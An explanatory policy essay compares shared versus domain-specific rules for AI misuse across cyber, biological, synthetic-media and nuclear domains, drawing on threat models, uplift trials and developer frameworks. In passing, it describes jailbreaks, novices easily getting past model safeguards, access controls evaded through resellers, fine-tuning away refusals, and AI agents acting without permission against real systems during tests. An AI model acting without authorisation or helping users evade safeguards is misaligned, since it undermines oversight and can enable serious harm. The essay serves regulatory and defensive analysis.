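# Separate or shared rules for AI misuse: cyberattacks, biological weapons, synthetic media and nuclear weapons compared

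## The four kinds of misuse and the choice between one set of rules and several

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Legislators, regulators and AI companies write rules against several kinds of it, including breaking into computers, working on biological or nuclear weapons, and making fake images, audio and video of real people. They have to decide which rules should cover one kind of misuse and which should cover all of them.

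Two American cases show how much the kinds of misuse can differ. If a woman finds an AI-generated fake nude picture of herself on a social media site, she can ask the site to remove it, and the site then has 48 hours to take down the picture and any identical copies it knows of. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) began enforcing that duty in May, and it advises consumers that the law covers AI deepfakes as well as real images. The other case took place out of public view and is described in *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, an account by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, spent a year testing Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge in a secure environment.

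Neither the removal duty nor secret government testing before release would work for both cases. When someone learns about weapon design from a chatbot, there is no victim yet, so nobody could file a removal request. Deleting the conversation by the deadline would not help either, because the reader would still remember it. Testers could establish that an image model can produce a convincing nude, but the picture is an abuse because the woman in it did not agree, and they cannot find that out by examining the model.

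### Misuse and its four domains

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research written by more than 100 experts, divides the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (those that come from wide deployment across society). Misuse here means malicious use, in which somebody intends the harm, so it excludes some alarming events. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two developers published accounts of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that had acted without permission against real systems and people during tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute itself counted nineteen such events. Such damage needs rules too, but it involves no malicious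 user to deter or lock out.

Misuse falls into four areas, or domains:

- Cyber misuse means using AI to enter, steal from or damage computer systems without permission. A criminal might have a model search a company's software for a flaw and then write the code that exploits it.
- Biological misuse means using AI to help turn a pathogen or toxin into a weapon. An example would be a person with no laboratory training who relies on a chatbot for the guidance that a trained colleague would otherwise give.
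- Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has made or altered. They include deepfakes, which show people saying or doing things they never said or did. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, mentions a Swiss businessman who transferred several million francs after fraudsters cloned the voice of his business partner.
- Nuclear misuse means using AI to help build a nuclear weapon or obtain the material for one. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) contrasts a scientist who asks about reactors with a spy who probes for weapons secrets.

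The four kinds of misuse can overlap. A thief who clones a manager's voice to talk an employee out of a password has committed both synthetic media misuse and cyber misuse, and a rule-writer has to say which rules then apply. Nuclear misuse tends to be grouped with other threats under the abbreviation CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) rather than treated separately. Bengio and colleagues give chapters to AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks, but none to nuclear risks. Rescorla covers all four CBRN threats in a single case study, while noting that nuclear material is far harder to get than the ingredients of many chemical and biological weapons. A rule about "CBRN" therefore pools several threats, whether or not its drafters considered separating them.

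### The terms that the rules use

Most of the AI in question is general-purpose. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses that term for a model that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) attribute this generality to how the model is trained. A program that scores loan applications learns that one task from past loans, whereas a language model learns by filling in missing words across huge amounts of text and can then write poems, legal drafts and computer code. The model is the trained core, and Bengio and colleagues use "system" for the model together with the chat window, filters and other parts that make it a product.

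A safeguard is any measure that makes a model or service harder to misuse. Rescorla describes two main techniques for chatbots that a company runs on its own computers: training the model to refuse certain requests, and filtering its inputs and outputs. Other safeguards include watching accounts for suspicious patterns and limiting who may sign up. A filter is often a classifier, a separate program that sorts requests or answers and flags or blocks the ones it scores as harmful. Anthropic, which built one for nuclear conversations with the NNSA's help, compares it to an email spam filter. A classifier can err by letting a dangerous question through or by blocking a student's nuclear engineering homework.

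Red-teaming means having skilled people try to make a system fail or misbehave, as the NNSA's staff did. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on many kinds of harmful request. Red-teaming is one form of evaluation, which is any systematic assessment of what a model can do, how it behaves and what effects it may have. Evaluators can test a model with its safeguards on, to measure how well they hold, or off, to measure what the model could do for somebody who had got past them. Developers frequently supply the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI models, with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

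Refusals, filters and monitoring all depend on a company that runs the model and can watch how it is used. The developer loses this control once it releases an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine the model's behaviour) and then run and alter the model in private. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. The weights matter most for misuse, because a user who has them can leave off the developer's filters and weaken or remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. The developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

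Vetted access is the reverse arrangement, in which a developer gives a capability only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) describes a case from June 2026. Anthropic released a limited version of its most advanced model to the public as Fable, but kept access to the full model, Mythos, tightly restricted because of cybersecurity fears.

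### Rules for one domain and rules for all

A domain-specific rule covers one kind of misuse. The duty to remove intimate images within 48 hours is an example, and it would make no sense for software flaws. A cross-domain rule applies in the same words to every kind of misuse. An example is a duty on developers to publish a safety framework, which sets out how the company will manage risks of any kind as its models grow more capable.

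Lawyers distinguish between horizontal and sectoral rules, which only roughly matches the distinction between shared and separate rules for AI misuse. Sectoral rules follow industries and the agencies that supervise them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration covers health claims and the FTC covers deceptive business practices, and a single fake video might concern either. Respondents to the survey in *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) worried most about text in health, audio in finance and video in politics, a pattern that neither the EU's horizontal approach nor the American sectoral one follows. Even a rule for synthetic media alone may be too coarse if it treats a cloned voice on the telephone and a doctored campaign film alike.

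People also tend to confuse the choice between one set of rules and several with the question of whether a rule binds a model's maker or its user. Either kind of rule can cover one domain or all of them. Anthropic's nuclear classifier is a maker's measure that concerns a single domain, while a statute that raised the sentence for any crime in which the offender used AI would bind users and cover every domain. Whether rules bind makers or users matters in practice because authorities that have only prohibitions on what people do with a system must wait for the harm before they can act. Schwab and colleagues, who mapped twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, found such prohibitions nearly four times as often as prohibitions on what a system can do.

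Most regimes mix domain-specific and cross-domain rules. The EU's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models as a class, and many of the jurisdictions in that mapping use both sectoral and general instruments. The United States combines its removal duty for intimate images with voluntary agreements under which CAISI tests models before release. A single rule can also have shared and domain-specific parts. A requirement to test models before release can be worded the same way for all four domains, but the questions in the nuclear test and who may read the answers depend on secrecy law, which has no bearing on deepfakes.

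The practical question is therefore which duties belong in the common layer and which in the separate layers beneath it. A common duty to report serious incidents, for example, is hard to write because "serious" is hard to define. A threshold based on deaths or financial losses would catch a biological attack but miss ten thousand separate deepfakes that each fell below it. Schwab and colleagues found no mechanism for adding up related incidents of that kind in the regimes they mapped.

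### The case for separate rules and the case for common ones

Those who want separate rules argue that the people who commit the harm, the steps they take, the frequency of attempts and the defences that work all differ between domains. Rescorla concludes that the appropriate mitigations "are inherently domain specific": proof of origin for authentic pictures and recordings, better security for software, and control of the materials that go into weapons. Wang and colleagues argue that the uses of a general-purpose model have no common purpose, so a regulator who writes one rule for all of them must rely on technical properties such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Because these are often poor guides to harm, the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and impacts.

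One argument for common rules is that a few companies make the most capable models, and the same model can help someone forge media, break into networks or try to build a weapon. Schwab and colleagues point out that training fixes a model's capabilities, that every product built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them all. An authority that examines one use at a time will therefore see only part of what the model can do. The domains also share safeguards, so one jailbreak may work in several of them at once. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, warns in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that safeguards vary greatly by company and by domain, so an attacker refused by one model could try another. On this view, testing, reporting and accountability rules should be the same for everyone, because a gap at one company undermines the precautions that the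 others take.

Each camp can accept the other's main facts. Rescorla grants that safeguards on company-run models are modestly effective, and nobody thinks a test for weapons knowledge would catch a deepfake. The camps disagree largely about where misuse can still be stopped. If most would-be misusers depend on models that a handful of companies run, duties on those companies cover all four domains at once. If open-weight models serve them well enough, such duties affect few of them, and defence depends more on measures such as website controls, software patches and security at uranium stores, where the domains have much less in common. The best place to stop misuse may well differ by domain.

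### The decisions in order

Somebody who writes or judges rules against misuse faces a run of decisions, each of which narrows the ones after it.

1. Describe the threat. A threat model is a written account of who would do the harm, by what steps, what stops them now and what AI changes. Without one, a rule may guard a step that no attacker needs.
2. Measure what AI adds. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have, such as a search engine or a textbook.
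3. Estimate how often misuse happens. The base rate is its frequency among all uses, or per year, before any warning sign is considered. Where it is very low, even an accurate classifier may raise mostly false alarms.
4. Choose where to intervene: at the model, the user, the physical material or the platform that spreads the result.
5. Write the rules for each domain. Nuclear misuse makes a sensible starting point, since secrecy and scarce material constrain its rules so heavily. Biological misuse, cyber misuse and synthetic media follow.
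6. Settle what the domains share. This has to wait for the domain rules, because a duty is common only if the same words do useful work in all four.
7. Test the safeguards across domains, in case a weakness that a tester finds in one of them also opens the others.

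## Describing the threat in each domain

A threat model describes who the actor is, what steps they would take, what obstacle they face now and what AI changes. Rule-writers also need to know what defenders can do after the misuse occurs.

The fraud on the Swiss businessman, in which criminals cloned his partner's voice, shows how the answers fit together. Thieves in a fraud like this have modest skills. They must pick a victim, find out whom the victim trusts, imitate that person on the telephone and collect the money. Imitation used to be the hard step because few thieves can convincingly impersonate a particular stranger. AI makes it easy but leaves the other steps unchanged. A bank may still be able to stop the transfer if the victim reports it quickly. Listing these steps helps a rule-writer see that a ban on cloning voices without consent addresses only one of them. Requiring firms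 to call back and confirm large payments protects the payment step, however the thieves imitated the voice.

Developers write threat models for much larger harms. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, summarised two of them in July 2026 in the system card for its GPT-5.6 models, a public report on their tests and safeguards. The biological one covers both novices and experts whom AI might help to make and use a known biological or chemical agent. OpenAI expects such people to probe the model persistently with questions that legitimate scientists might also ask. It hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help at many steps. It therefore worries more about sustained assistance than about a single answer that slips past a filter, and it relies on frequent refusals and account bans to disrupt that assistance.

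OpenAI's cyber threat model has three scenarios: an intrusion into industrial control systems, an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, and a theft of billions from international banks. The actors are existing mid-tier states, cyberterrorist groups and criminal operations, which OpenAI judges currently lack the skills, staff time, hardware or budget to succeed while evading defences. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was much better than earlier models at sustained research into software flaws, but that this did not necessarily remove the obstacles at well-defended targets. So it also designed safeguards against moderately skilled people and small groups who attack large numbers of poorly defended systems in the hope of breaking into some.

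Publishing a threat model can be dangerous. OpenAI has written four scenarios for new kinds of biological threat and shared them only with selected outside parties, because the details might help an attacker. A law requiring developers to publish their threat models in full would need an exception for such material.

### Whether knowledge helps attackers or defenders more

The domains differ most on the last of the five questions, what defenders can do. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to answer it. The paper responds to a dispute that began in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text-writing program, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics used arguments from computer security: attackers will build their own version anyway, defenders need to study the weapon,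 and secrecy protects nobody. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that these arguments were often right about software flaws, but that nobody had shown them to be right about AI.

They ask whether publishing a piece of knowledge would help attackers or defenders more. They consider two factors on the attackers' side.

- Counterfactual possession is whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication. They might discover it themselves or learn it from other attackers. Researchers often add that some other group will soon publish the same result, but Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument. They would have researchers ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to take.
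- Absorption and application capacity is whether attackers can use what they read. They have to notice and understand it, and they may need a great deal of money, equipment and further knowledge before it is any use to them. Defensive knowledge can also help them, as when the design of a detector shows how to avoid detection.

The same two questions apply to defenders. A warning helps them a lot when a system has many hidden weaknesses, but very little when everybody can already see the one obvious misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe then ask how many more people will work on a solution once the knowledge is public, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. Whether one exists depends on whether the weakness is superficial or fundamental, whether defenders can detect the attack, whether detection is enough to stop or deter it, and whether the attack would overwhelm any defence.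 Spreading a solution can be easy, as when one engineer changes a website's code for all its visitors, or hard, as when every building owner has to install new locks.

The greater the potential harm, the larger the net effect of publication, whether it helps attackers or defenders more. The framework covers only deliberate harm and leaves out the general benefits of open science, so a finding that publication helps attackers more than defenders is not enough to decide whether to publish.

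A publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to have discovered it. The zone is wider for some kinds of knowledge than for others. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, the zone extends up to nearly the most skilled people. If a software flaw is published with ready-made code that exploits it, the zone extends down to people with hardly any expertise. A single AI release can help several groups: its scientific insight helps the most skilled, its code helps the less skilled, and its trained weights help people who could not afford the training.

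### The four domains compared

The table gives answers to four of these questions for each domain. Answers marked "paper" follow from Shevlane and Dafoe's own examples, and those marked "extension" cover cases they did not work through.

| Domain and example | Would attackers have the knowledge anyway? | Can they apply it? | Does an effective defence exist? | How costly is it to spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
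| Cyber: a software flaw | Paper: probably, since flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries | Paper: yes for some flaws, given ready-made code | Paper: yes, a patch, often within weeks | Paper: cheap where software updates itself. Extension: costly for old industrial equipment |
| Biological: a new virus | Extension: seldom for a new agent, more often for a known one | Extension: only with laboratory skill | Paper: not for every virus; HIV had no vaccine | Extension: costly, since whole populations may need doses |
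| Synthetic media: a cloned voice | Extension: yes, through ready-made tools | Extension: yes, with little skill | Paper: in part; forgers can train against detectors | Paper: costly, because people would have to change their habits |
| Nuclear: uranium enrichment | Extension: the basics, but seldom the working detail | Paper: some states could. Extension: small groups lack the material | Paper: no adequate one | Extension: costly, for shelters that protect only in part |

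Disclosing flaws makes most sense in software. A patch removes the flaw completely and can reach millions of computers overnight. There is a constant supply of flaws, so an attacker may well find a particular one without help, and keeping it secret would then leave users exposed. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publishing a flaw is reasonable once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch.

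AI has since made it possible to find and exploit flaws in larger numbers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber, which it offers only to vetted customers, to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to help develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI has sent 304 critical Linux findings to the kernel's maintainers, with proposed patches. If models both find flaws and draft patches, the main limits may become the time maintainers have to check the patches and users' readiness to install them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may favour defence. OpenAI does not expect it to last unless governments and companies use it.

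Publishing research on how to make a dangerous virus can help defenders, mainly by speeding up work on a vaccine. But some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and then the research mostly helps attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe allow that the balance might favour publication where scientists could develop a treatment within a reasonable time, so the answer varies from one biological agent to another. Spreading a remedy is also much harder than in software, because factories have to make the doses and people have to agree to take them.

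The nuclear example is whether anyone should have published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication would have made countries like India and Pakistan more able to destroy each other's cities and would have protected neither. Knowing how to build a centrifuge does not help a country shelter its people from an attack. They also note that nuclear weapons can deter attacks, because an attacker risks retaliation. Deterrence works between states but is much weaker against a small group with no territory to retaliate against.

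One example of the threat from synthetic media is a 2019 fraud in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software that detects cloned voices might need to listen in on private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Telling the public to trust less of what they hear may also lead them to disbelieve true recordings.

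Nuclear weapons and cloned voices are therefore alike in lacking a defence that is both good and cheap. Secrecy makes sense for nuclear weapons because the knowledge is still scarce and most people could not use it, but it does little against voice cloning because ready-made tools have already spread. Rules based only on the columns on defence would treat the two alike and be wrong for one of them.

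Shevlane and Dafoe put no numbers on their factors and say that much more work is needed on how to measure and weigh them. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They were also writing about published research, whereas a chatbot answers follow-up questions. This probably widens the Goldilocks zone at the lower end, because people who could not have applied a paper on their own can ask what went wrong. How much it widens the zone is a question for the trials of what AI adds.

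### How OpenAI sorts the same domains

A company that has to decide which dangers to test for before each release faces a similar sorting problem. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It gives full treatment, as a "tracked category", to a capability whose risk passes five tests:

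1. Plausible: it is possible to trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible threat model within the area reaches the scale just described.
4. Net new: the outcome was out of reach, at that scale, at that cost or for that actor, with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

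Two of these closely resemble questions that Shevlane and Dafoe ask. "Net new" is a form of counterfactual possession, and "irremediable" concerns whether an effective defence exists. Their framework has no equivalent of the measurability test, which reflects OpenAI's position as a developer that must decide whether each model has crossed a threshold.

Biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity both passed. The third tracked category, AI that improves itself, is not a kind of misuse. Each category has a High threshold, above which OpenAI must have strong safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, above which it also needs them during development. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives novices (people with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches the High threshold for cyber if it removes bottlenecks to scaling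 up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. So the biological threshold mostly concerns how many people could attack, while the cyber threshold mostly concerns how much each attacker could do. A model at the High level for biology lowers the bottom of the Goldilocks zone, and one at the Critical level, which would let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, raises the top.

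OpenAI made nuclear and radiological capabilities a "research category", which it studies without setting thresholds. It says that basic information on weapon design is public, that the expertise needed for a working weapon is extensive and classified, and that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get. It cannot fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It still expects nuclear risks to be of substantially greater severity, so it gives them priority in its research. The domain seems to have failed chiefly on measurability, at least for a company working alone. Government staff with the right clearances were able to test Anthropic's Claude for nuclear knowledge, so a state may be able to measure a domain that a developer cannot.

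Synthetic media has no category. The closest was persuasion, which earlier versions of the framework covered and OpenAI removed in 2025. According to the change log, OpenAI now handles persuasion through its Model Spec (its written rules for how its models should behave), a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. OpenAI said it removed the category because persuasion did not meet the criteria, which centre on severe harm, and because many of its problems need solutions across society, such as standards for showing where a picture or recording came from.

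Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) put the changed treatment of mass manipulation in its headline. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had downgraded and excluded key risk areas. The objection has some force, for the same reason that a reporting threshold based on deaths would miss thousands of separate deepfakes. OpenAI would reply that it still polices persuasion by other means, but those means have no thresholds, and no persuasion test result would delay a release under the framework.

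The second document is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI still bases its own practice on the earlier framework. The new one covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had removed manipulation from its voluntary policy but includes it in this document, which it wrote to satisfy the law.

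OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for cyber offence, with examples of each, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It argues that many manipulation risks, including influence operations, "are best addressed through system level mitigations", such as monitoring after release, and less well by evaluating the model beforehand. This is reasonable, since a persuasive paragraph may be an advertisement or part of a covert campaign, depending on who sends it and to whom. However, OpenAI's monitoring covers only its own users. The CBRN category also has three tiers, but OpenAI defines the upper two entirely in biological and chemical terms. For nuclear weapons, it repeats that it cannot fully study them outside a classified setting and promises to keep consulting national security officials.

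Google DeepMind also sorts its thresholds by domain. In April 2026 it added a new level, the tracked capability level, to its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025), but only in certain domains.

### A different law or a different annex

These differences between threat models do not by themselves show that each domain needs its own law. A legislature could pass one law with a common procedure and put the provisions specific to each domain in an annex.

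OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is some evidence that shared rules with an annex for each domain can work. OpenAI uses this single document to answer to both California and the EU. It sets one procedure for finding, judging and reducing risks and for reporting incidents, and it contains separate tiers for each domain, much like annexes. GPT-5.6's safeguards are organised in a similar way. Its monitors for biology and cyber share one design, which first sorts conversations by topic and then judges whether an answer crosses the line. OpenAI draws that line separately for each domain and runs separate vetted-access programmes for biologists and security researchers. On OpenAI's own test sets, the monitor flagged 94.8% of the risky biological material but only 80.6% of the cyber material. A single legal pass mark would be too lax for biology or out of reach for cyber, so each domain's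 annex should set its own.

The arrangement works less well for nuclear weapons and synthetic media, where the common duty to test before release gives OpenAI little to write down. In these domains the threat model changes more than what the duty requires. It changes who may write the test and read the result for nuclear weapons, and who must act and when for synthetic media. Once somebody has posted a fake nude, the people best placed to limit the harm are often those who run the website, and an annex to a developer's testing duty would not bind them.

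This suggests that an annex is enough when two domains differ only in what a developer should test for or how much capability is too much, but that they need separate provisions when they differ in who owes the duty, when it falls due or who may check compliance. Cyber fits both descriptions. In its October 2026 proposals, OpenAI asks for harmonised rules on transparency and accountability for the leading developers, but it also asks governments to impose security requirements on the services that host models, on the firms that build products with them and on users. OpenAI has an interest in facing one set of rules, so its support for harmonisation is weak evidence that harmonised rules are better. That interest does less to explain its request for extra cyber duties, some of which would fall on OpenAI itself.

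Whether one law or several cover AI misuse affects how quickly the rules can change, since an agency can usually amend an annex faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The choice may otherwise matter less, because a single statute can have separate chapters, each with its own duty-holders. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cyber. In August 2026 it paused part of its training for two weeks after early signs that a coming model might reach the Critical level for cyber. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating in September. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*,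 quotes ratings of Critical for cyber and High for biology for November's models. Thresholds written into a statute in early 2025 would have needed revision within about a year and a half.

When rules are easy to amend, a domain is easy to drop. OpenAI was able to drop persuasion from its voluntary framework by issuing a new version, and an agency under pressure could do the same with a domain listed in an annex. A legislature can guard against this by naming the domains in the statute and leaving only the thresholds and tests to the annexes. A developer or regulator without a good test for one of the domains would then have to say so publicly, as OpenAI now does for manipulation, and could not leave the domain off the list.

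## Measuring what AI adds to each kind of misuse

A rule that attaches duties to a dangerous capability needs a test for whether a model has it. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what people could already do without it. A correct answer to a dangerous question is not enough to show marginal risk, because people may be able to find the same answer in a library or with a search engine.

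Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, worked out how to assess marginal risk for open-weight models. One of their examples is a disagreement about biology. Some researchers had shown that such models give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, while others replied that the same information was on the internet. Both observations were true, but only the second compared the model with anything. Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to take six steps:

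1. Identify the threat: the kind of misuse, how it would happen, who would commit it and with what resources.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Give evidence of marginal risk: what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt, including by using AI themselves.
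6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how quickly models will improve.

A good threat model already covers most of the first three steps. Kapoor and colleagues picked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and judged how fully it carried out each step.

| Kind of misuse | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Uncertainty |
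|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam emails tailored to the victim | full | part | none | none | part | none |
| Cyberattacks | part | none | part | none | part | none |
| Disinformation | full | part | none | none | part | full |
| Biological weapons | full | none | part | none | none | none |
| Voice-cloning scams | full | part | part | part | part | full |
| Non-consensual intimate images | full | part | none | part | part | none |
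| AI-generated child sexual abuse material | full | full | full | full | full | full |

Only the study of child sexual abuse material was complete. The three studies that provided evidence of marginal risk all concern synthetic media. The biological and cyber studies provided none, although worries about those two domains drove much of the opposition to open models. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, and one study cannot represent a field. They included no study of nuclear weapons.

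They also carried out the six steps for two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the models too. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake intimate images, because users can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop or a phone. Their judgment on software flaws depended on their stated assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not shift the balance between attackers and defenders.

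The size of the marginal risk also depends on the comparison. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with either its new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, a model that people could already use. This is a sensible way to test whether one more release adds risk, but if every developer compares its model with the previous release, each may find a small difference while the total risk keeps growing. A rule that relies on marginal risk should therefore specify its baseline, and the internet without AI is probably the most stable choice.

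### Biology: trials with novices

An uplift trial is designed like a drug trial. The organisers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, give both groups the same task and compare the results.

RAND, an American research institute, published an early trial in 2024. According to Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. It found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly two times in three. With so few teams, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also used models from the summer of 2023, so it is mainly of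 historical interest.

Newer trials on computer-based tasks found large effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Novices with access to several leading 2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards to obtain sensitive information.

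Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives results for the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about diagnosing and fixing problems in experiments. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. Novices with AI scored 28%, a fourfold gain but still a low score. The latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%, so the novices left much of the models' ability unused. The article also reports that in December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments.

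Laboratory work is a harder test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had internet access with AI tools blocked. The others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

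Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and got further on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

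This result does not rule out that AI helps in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The novices also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the trial left out obstacles that a real attacker would meet.

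Researchers also disagree about why the novices failed. A common explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing experiments and cannot get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts and found that bad advice was part of the cause. One task began with choosing DNA fragments at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly because they had ordered the right fragments, but many had also ordered wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 began their last attempt with the right fragments and method, and 12 people succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41%, about twice what the original count implied.

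Rodriguez and colleagues concede that those who chose wrongly might have failed in the lab anyway. Those who chose well may also have been more careful workers, which would make 41% too high for the whole group. More importantly for rules, Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held the novices back. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and warn against relying on attackers' inexperience as a defence.

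Trials with novices may also miss the people who gain most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that users with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. These users fall in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

### Biology: five cases from Anthropic's records

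A developer's records supplement trials of what people could do with a model by showing what some of its users have tried. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biological cases. Anthropic knows of no other company that has published such evidence.

The first case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to study, at a military research institute, changes that could make the mosquito-borne virus chikungunya spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and later used other companies' models for requests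 that Claude would refuse.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that the models gave mostly clerical help. In the third, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier did not block the work, which was explicitly about weakening a virus. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, which can be used to develop painkillers as well as poisons. One of these researchers told Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports.

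Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries. The people involved are working scientists, and the company wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm". None of the five cases is therefore proven misuse. They do show that researchers on sensitive projects evade access controls, sometimes with help from a commercial reseller. Anthropic does not see them as a sign of an imminent threat.

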